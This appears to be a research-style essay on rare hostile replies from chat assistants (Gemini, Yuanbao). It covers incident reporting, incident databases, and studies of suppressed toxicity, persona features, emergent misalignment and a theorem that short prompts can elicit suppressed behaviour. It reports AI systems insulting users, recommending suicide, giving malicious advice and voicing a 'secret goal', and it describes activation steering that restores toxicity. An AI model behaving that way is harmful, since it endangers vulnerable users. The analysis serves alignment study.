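A screen recording, such as the one Jianghan published of Yuanbao's insults, is harder to fake than a screenshot because it can show the person scrolling through the conversation in the real app. But it may not show messages the user deleted earlier or custom instructions saved in the settings.

Only the company's logs can settle most of these doubts, and outsiders have to take the company's word for what the logs contain. Tencent said the insults to Jianghan had nothing to do with what he had done, which is fairly credible because it was embarrassing to admit. Readers have more reason to ask for evidence when a company blames the user or calls a screenshot fake, because the company is then defending itself.

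Reporters may not use good evidence even when it is public. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* said the exact details of the interaction had not been disclosed, although anyone could open the full chat from Reddit.

### The cases that stay private

People share the worst replies most widely, which makes chat assistants look worse than they are. But most hostile replies never become public, so people also underestimate how often they happen.

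The people a hostile reply would hurt most may be the least likely to post it. Sumedha Reddy told CBS News that the message had luckily gone to someone who had her support. Someone who had been confiding in an assistant about suicidal thoughts would have to publish those thoughts, or at least admit to them, to show the reply in context. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI harms, describes a user who had treated a chatbot as a therapist, then deleted the chats and the account, and was still terrified that the conversations would leak. That user seems unlikely to post a link to a hostile reply.

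People who fear sharing their chat logs have some reason to. Fortune (2026) reported that Reddit users had found a search phrase that brought up many shared Claude chats in Google, on subjects from erotica to work notes. Users had chosen to share those chats, though presumably not with everyone. Anyone who publishes a full log to prove that an assistant was abusive takes the same risk.

Some users can't publish proof of a hostile reply. A link to a chat in a company's ChatGPT workspace opens only for members of that workspace, so an employee who gets one there can show the public only a screenshot, and may break the employer's rules by doing so.

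The public sees the most shocking replies, which aren't necessarily the most harmful. A mild "nobody needs you" in a conversation about loneliness could do more damage than a theatrical death wish in a homework session, but it would make a much weaker headline.

Publicity may also influence which problems companies fix. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison says he has heard that AI providers talk internally about "screenshot attacks", bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. If a company works hardest on these, viral cases could become rarer while other bad replies stay as common as before.

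### What incident databases add

The two best-known databases of AI incidents record cases with dates and categories, but they rely mainly on the press, so their entries reflect the same selection that produced the news stories. Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories.

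*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the media favour surprising or controversial incidents, that only a very small fraction of reported incidents reach the AI Incident Database, and that nearly all of those come from English-language coverage. Mengesha and colleagues found that just 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, mostly after coming across an article in their usual reading.

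Entries in the AI Incident Database can be incomplete and inaccurate. The Yuanbao entry lists only one report, Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026), although several other outlets covered the story. It also names RedNote as one of the implicated AI systems, but RedNote was only the social network where Jianghan complained.

The OECD's monitor, by contrast, admits too much. Its entry on Jianghan's insults, *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction*, belongs there. But it also includes *Claude AI's Hypothetical Endorsement of Harm Sparks Safety Concerns* (2026), about a viral answer to a hypothetical question that harmed nobody. Because its software groups articles within a four-day window, a story that stays in the news for weeks can appear as several incidents. Anyone searching it for hostile replies would have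 to remove the duplicates and the provoked answers by hand.

Trends in the number of reported hostile replies are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI systems, notes that more public attention to AI brings in more reports, while each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, hostile replies could become more frequent while the number reported stays flat.

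Mengesha and colleagues compared estimated and recorded cases of a related behaviour, in which chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm or fail to discourage them. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of user numbers, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in the US in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, the OECD monitor contained one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Nearly all the recorded cases involved physical harm, while most of the estimated conversations presumably did not, so the two counts are not fully comparable.

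Cases recorded in the database tripled, and so did the estimated number of conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, from about 4 million to 12 million. The share of those conversations that went wrong fell from about 60% to about a third, which Mengesha and colleagues attribute to improved safeguards. The exact percentages are uncertain because the estimates assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Still, anyone who looked only at the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, when individual conversations were probably getting safer.

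Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the total number of cases by comparing two incomplete lists. If one list has 10 cases, another has 12 and 8 appear on both, the estimated total is 10 × 12 / 8, or 15. The method assumes the lists are independent, but these two databases draw on largely the same news. A case the press ignored would be missing from both, so the overlap would be too high and the estimate too low.

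Studying social media directly bypasses the press, but the posts are still a selected sample. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. They sorted the posts into 47 detailed categories, none of them about an assistant insulting its user. Such posts may be rare, but the researchers also excluded all comments and any post shorter than 50 words, so they would have missed a screenshot of an insult with a one-line caption.

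## What do rare hostile replies imply about what the model has learned?

We can learn almost nothing about what a model is really like from the bare fact that it produced a hostile reply, though many people take such a reply as a glimpse of its true character. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a model that samples without truncation gives every possible string of tokens some probability. That includes the death wish that Gemini sent to Vidhay Reddy, and also a version of it with a compliment in place of every insult.

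A single hostile reply proves only that its probability was above zero, which was already known before the product launched and would be true even of a model trained only on cookbooks. If the product discards unlikely tokens, the reply proves slightly more, because each token in it must have been among the likelier ones at that point.

The probability of a hostile reply, and how it changes with context, are much better evidence of what the model has learned. If a model has a 50% chance of replying with abuse in some conversation, it has learned to respond that way there, whereas a model with a one-in-a-billion chance has learned almost completely not to. Outsiders rarely know the probability or how it changes, but they can read the reply, and its form rules out one explanation.

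### Why the insult was not noise

Google's word for the message to Reddy, "non-sensical", suggests something close to random output. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and that at any point in an English text about 100 of them would continue it sensibly. The message was about 60 words long, so call it 60 tokens. The chance that 60 random tokens form sensible English of any kind is

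(100 / 100,000)^60 = 10^−180

A program that wrote 2.5 billion random replies a day would take about 4 × 10^170 days to produce one sensible message, and that message would probably not be an insult.

We can also estimate how strongly the model must have favoured hostile words once it had started. Let hᵢ be the probability that token i keeps the reply on its hostile course, given that all the earlier tokens did. The total probability of all such replies, whatever their wording, is

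h₁ × h₂ × h₃ × … × h₆₀

An assistant that writes about a trillion replies a year would hardly ever produce one with an average probability far below one in a trillion. If the 60 factors multiply to one in a trillion, their geometric mean is 10^(−12/60), or 0.63. So even if the improbability was spread evenly over the whole message, the model gave hostile continuations a 63% chance at each step. If one or two early words account for most of the improbability, as seems likely given how an opening constrains the rest of the message, the other factors must be close to 1.

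A hostile reply with a target, a tone and a build-up implies that the model has learned an organised way of writing abuse, though it very rarely writes any. People disagree about how to explain this. The model could be reproducing ordinary human text that post-training made unlikely, playing one of the many characters it can write, revealing a self that the assistant's manners conceal, or mistaking what kind of text comes next. Some of these explanations are compatible.

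### Suppressed or removed?

The simplest explanation is that pretraining text contains a lot of abuse, so a model that learns to predict that text well also learns to write abuse. Post-training then makes abuse unlikely in an assistant's replies.

Making hostile replies unlikely takes a much smaller change to a model than erasing its ability to write them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fresh from pretraining would answer a polite homework question with the kind of abuse found on forums once in 1,000 tries. Reducing that to one in a billion means dividing the odds by about a million. If one early word decides whether the reply is abusive, that takes a change of about 13.8 in the gap between two logits. The model can keep everything it knows about insults, and developers would want it to, because an assistant that knew nothing about abuse couldn't moderate a forum or write a convincing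 bully.

Post-training also has trouble correcting very rare mistakes. In some methods, the model writes replies and a scoring system rewards or penalises them. If each reply has a one-in-a-billion chance of being hostile, 10 million training samples have about a 1% chance of including a hostile one, and the scoring system can only penalise replies that appear. Developers can write bad examples by hand, but only for contexts they think of.

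Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how such training affected a model's ability to write toxic text. They used GPT-2 medium, a small text predictor rather than a chat assistant. From 561,808 online comments labelled by people as toxic or not, they found a direction in the model's activations that marked toxic text. They then looked for weights that pushed activations in that direction, and found that some of them promoted words such as "idiots" and "losers".

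They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the better one in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. They tested the model on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text and used an automated tool to score its continuations for toxicity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

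| Model | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After preference training | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| After preference training, with seven vectors rescaled | 0.458 | 23.30 |

The training halved the toxicity score but barely changed the weights that promoted toxic words. The score fell because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the model's activations away from the region where those weights switch on. Lee and colleagues then enlarged that region by multiplying seven vectors by ten. Toxicity returned to its original level, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as it had before.

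This is clear evidence of suppression in one model, but GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and the prompts tended to elicit toxic text. Commercial assistants go through far more post-training, which might change the model more. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes in GPT-2 medium stayed small because such training methods penalise a model for moving far from its pretrained version, and a company could relax that penalty.

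More recent work on a larger model suggests the same. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To find one, the researchers had the model write passages showing the trait and passages showing its opposite, then took the difference between the average activations of the two sets. One of their four traits was impoliteness, which they define as responding in a rude or hostile tone. This is closer to hostile replies than compliance with harmful requests is.

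Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. When the researchers added a vector from a pretraining snapshot to the finished assistant's activations, the assistant showed more of the trait. Even the earliest vectors worked, although their direction was still quite far from the final one (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical).

During post-training, imitating sample dialogues reduced the effect of the impoliteness vector, presumably because the samples were polite. The effect of the "evil" vector, which represents wanting to harm or manipulate people, fell only with DPO. A company that trains mainly on courteous examples might therefore get an assistant that seldom says "get lost" but isn't much less likely to say something malicious in a pleasant tone.

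These experiments show that the finished model can still write rudely when someone pushes its activations in that direction, but not how often it does so without that push. Each test used 20 neutral prompts with ten replies to each, far too few to catch a behaviour that occurs once in a million replies.

### The assistant as one character among many

Marks and colleagues think the model's knowledge is better organised than in the leftover-text account, which treats abuse as just a kind of writing. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to write many characters, and post-training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant. A hostile reply could then be the model writing a different character, or writing the assistant as a person who has lost patience.

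Some assistants seem to borrow from human characters. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Gemini models sometimes express extreme distress when they struggle with difficult code. Developers are unlikely to have trained for either behavior. Yuanbao's "get lost" to a programmer who kept asking for changes would fit the pattern, since many people have said similar things in that position.

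Lu and colleagues found signs of the same organisation before post-training. When they repeated their analysis of 275 roles on the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B, the main dimensions separating the roles were almost identical to those in the finished assistant. When they pushed two pretrained models towards the assistant's end of the scale, the models described themselves more often as helpers such as therapists and consultants. Pushing finished assistants far the other way often produced mystical or theatrical prose. The message to Reddy, with its "stain on the universe", is also theatrical, but a similar style is weak evidence of a shared cause.

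They also found a partial remedy, which they call activation capping. Let h be the model's activations at some layer, v the direction that points towards the assistant, and τ a minimum value. At each token the software replaces h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the activations are far enough towards the assistant, h·v is above τ, so the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the formula raises h·v to τ. With the best settings, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on role-play prompts designed to defeat the safety training, with no loss on four tests of ability. It is unknown whether this method would reduce unprompted insults.

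### How narrow training can bring out a villain

The best evidence that models store something like a malicious character comes from experiments that bring one out by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also changed in conversations unrelated to code. When a user wrote that they felt bored, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy.

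The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of open questions 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Misaligned answers include malicious advice and praise of Nazi ideology, so these figures aren't rates of hostile replies. Still, the questions were harmless, and the bad advice could hurt the person asking.

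In control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a class. The insecure code implied that the writer was malicious only when the user hadn't asked for it. If the model were just picking up bad coding habits, the reason for the insecure code shouldn't have mattered.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation rose most after the model was trained on bad advice, then tested which ones caused misaligned answers. They named the feature with the strongest effect "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most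 to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

Several of the other strong features responded to sarcasm, and one responded to scathing reviews and promoted words such as "miserable" and "pathetic". GPT-4o therefore seems to have learned several kinds of abusive speaker rather than a single villain. Marks and colleagues describe a similar result from Chen and others (2025), who found a direction for "evil" in other models and broke it down into smaller features, including one for insults.

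In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features to their probable sources. In four open models, strengthening a single feature made well-behaved versions give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the characters come from human writing, although it links features to kinds of text and can't show which documents taught the model what.

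Wang and colleagues also describe a case much closer to the Gemini one. OpenAI keeps a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o for internal tests, which it trained to answer every request and never trained to refuse. This version sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject. The researchers hadn't known about the behaviour and think it was probably a side effect of the helpful-only training. No customer used that model, but the case shows that a developer can produce severe, unprompted hostility without training the model on examples of it.

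### How firm the character findings are

Later experiments suggest that bad training examples don't always bring out a bad character. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Training on insecure code brought out the misaligned character when the researchers adjusted only a small number of parameters, but moved the model away from it when they retrained the whole model on the same data. Their explanation is that playing a malicious coder is an easy way to fit the examples when few parameters can change, while a model with more adjustable parameters learns the narrow skill separately.

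Trying to keep the character out can also backfire, so a developer who uses the wrong method to train out hostility could end up with more of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports two such experiments by other researchers. In one, blocking the character's direction throughout a small fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while blocking a random direction left them at 4.4%. In the other, pushing a full fine-tune away from the character raised the rate from about 24% to about 51%, apparently because training overcompensated for the push.

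Other researchers doubt how solid the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports misalignment that was very sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to realign the model almost immediately, but most of that effect came from differences in the length of the replies. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. This casts some doubt on similar results elsewhere, including those of Wang and colleagues, who had realigned GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code.

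*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that harmful training might damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct instead of making the assistant more like a villain. To test this, the paper proposes training a model on harmful examples while forcing it to keep its other characters intact. If the assistant still turned malicious, the damage wouldn't be necessary for that change. A hostile reply after such damage would be weak evidence of which characters the model had learned.

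The disagreement is mostly about how fine-tuning brings out bad behaviour. For rare hostile replies, the more important finding is that directions for malice and rudeness exist before post-training and still work after it, which has held up across several models and methods. But most of the experiments here altered a model or steered its activations. Lu and colleagues tracked unaltered models through ordinary conversations, but they measured drift from the assistant's usual character, not hostility. No published study appears to include a recording of an unaltered assistant starting to insult a polite user.

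A company with the right logs could investigate the cause of a hostile reply by running the conversation through the same model and tracking features such as "toxic persona" before and after the first hostile word. If the features rose before that word, the conversation had brought out the hostile character. If they rose only afterwards, the word probably came first by chance and the model then continued as the sort of speaker who would say it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think this could work. In its experiments, a model's activations on a question, recorded before any harmful fine-tuning, helped predict how misaligned its answer would be after it.

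### What a mathematical result says about suppression

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that suppression leaves a model open to deliberate misuse, given some assumptions. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. They then assume that the model's distribution P is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

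P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed anything, and it must be above zero. The theorem also assumes that the bad part's average score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt, and that the two parts remain distinguishable. Distinguishable here means that after any number of sentences from the bad part, the expected log-ratio of the probabilities that P₋ and P₊ give to its next sentence is still above some β.

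Under those assumptions, for any ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need only be

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof builds the prompt from sentences that the bad part would write. Each one multiplies the odds that the bad part is writing by roughly exp(β), which is about 150 at β = 5. So even if the bad part's initial weight α is tiny, the bad part dominates after a few sentences.

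Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for Meta's LLaMA models, on traits such as agreeableness. With α at one in a billion and ε at 0.1, the formula gives five sentences at β = 5 and two at β = 20. At β = 5, making α 10,000 times smaller raises the number only to seven.

"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" treats a language model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components. The researchers couldn't extract these components from a real model, so they used a copy of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to be disagreeable in place of the bad one. The ordinary chat version began to behave badly after a prompt of about three sentences from the copy. The researchers also found signs that post-training reduces the bad component's weight (α) but makes it easier to distinguish from the rest (β), which would make bad behaviour rarer but easier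 to elicit deliberately. They leave this as a conjecture.

The paper's abstract extends the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, which is more than the theorem supports. An assistant could have a one-in-a-billion chance of an insult in every reply, whatever came before. No prompt would make insults more likely, because the assistant has no lasting bad component that a prompt could favour. This is the "uniform" product from the discussion of chance and context. We can't tell from one insult whether the theorem applies.

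The theorem also doesn't cover a polite user. It guarantees that some hostile prompt exists, and Reddy's quiz questions weren't one. Another result in the same paper makes his case look stranger. Each well-behaved reply already in a conversation counts as evidence for the good part, and Gemini had been answering normally for about 20 prompts. If the model had been choosing between a permanently nasty speaker and a permanently nice one, the nasty one should have been getting less likely.

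A character who is polite at first and then snaps would avoid this problem, because its early replies look just like the nice character's. Marks and colleagues discuss something similar, in which the model is writing a story whose plot eventually turns the assistant bad. Some LessWrong commenters guessed that Gemini was doing this.

### The case for a hidden self

The shoggoth picture goes further than saying that the model can write a villain, because it treats the politeness as an act too.

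Marks and colleagues point out that networks trained from scratch through self-play learned to pursue winning at chess and Go without any human character to imitate. If long post-training can create aims in a similar way, a language model might acquire some that don't belong to any character it plays. The researchers think this becomes more likely as companies do more post-training, and they are unsure how complete their own account is.

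A single hostile reply is poor evidence for it, though. Whatever odds someone gives the hidden self beforehand, the reply should change them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the reply if there is a hidden self) / (chance of the reply if there isn't)

Leftover text and learned characters would already produce an occasional insult, so the fraction is not obviously above 1. It may even be below 1, because a model that had hidden its contempt through billions of polite replies would gain nothing by revealing it to a student in the middle of a quiz.

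The content of apparent confessions is also evidence against a hidden self. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, saying roughly that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with making paperclips. That is the standard example in stories about AI takeover, and post-training is very unlikely to have given the model such an aim. Gemini's "This is for you, human" also sounds borrowed.

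They also looked at what happens outside the chat format, where a model putting on an act might be expected to drop it. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats as plain text, without the markers of a conversation, it continued with the technical data of a programming notebook, as a text predictor would, and showed no hidden personality.

In another test, a preference did carry over into text the model wrote as the user. The user's message said that a coin toss would decide whether the assistant got a harmless dice problem or a request to plan the poisoning of a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the message and fill in the result of the toss. It gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the dice problem and 1% to the other. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model mostly gave the two sides about equal probability. This is evidence against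 treating a finished assistant as a neutral predictor, but the preference was for the harmless task.

Proponents would need to show hostility that keeps the same aims across unrelated conversations and when the wording changes. Ideally, they would also show the model taking actions that advance those aims, especially when it has reason to believe nobody is checking. Interpretability could help as well. Finding a feature for contempt that is active during ordinary polite replies, and showing that removing it changes those replies, would be much better evidence than a screenshot of a hostile reply.

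### An ordinary mistake in an odd context

The least dramatic explanation is that the model misjudged what kind of text it was continuing. Marks and colleagues describe a user who sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a placeholder from computer code. The model replied with many lines of a Python script, as if the conversation had been part of a program. Another assistant, asked to repeat a single word over and over, eventually drifted into text that resembled its training data. In both cases the model seems to have stopped writing as the assistant, and neither reply suggests a hidden desire.

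A misreading of Reddy's muddled last message could also explain why Gemini departed from its usual behavior at that point. It explains the content less well, because garbled quiz text isn't normally followed by a message telling the user to die, so the abuse must still have come from something the model had learned. A full explanation therefore includes both the mistake and the learned character.

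### What a hostile reply does not show

The wording of a hostile reply doesn't show that the model meant harm. Meaning harm would require an aim that the insult served, but a model predicting the text of a threatening letter will write "you" and "please die" whether or not it has any aims.

Marks and colleagues think assistants use emotional language because the model predicts that a person in the assistant's position would express emotion. They also find it plausible, though highly uncertain, that AIs have conscious experiences. A hostile reply doesn't help settle whether they do, because a model that learned from angry people's writing would produce angry text either way. For the same reason, polite replies aren't evidence of goodwill.

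A hostile reply is also a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere, including whether it would help with a harmful request. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models that others had trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions, while the other models complied with harmful requests but didn't become malicious in general.

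Wang and colleagues found that even malicious behaviour comes in different kinds. Strengthening the "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without increasing its factual errors, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did increase them. Behaviour can also depend on the format of the answer. Some models that gave no misaligned answers to plain questions gave some when Betley and colleagues asked for the answers in the form of Python code. A model's behaviour in chat may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour as a coding agent.

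If an update made hostile replies ten times as common, that would be a reason to test the model for other problems, even if the new rate were still tiny. Harmful traits can occur together. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though their tests of the model's answers still showed no misalignment. A developer who tracked the feature during training could have seen the change before any user encountered it.
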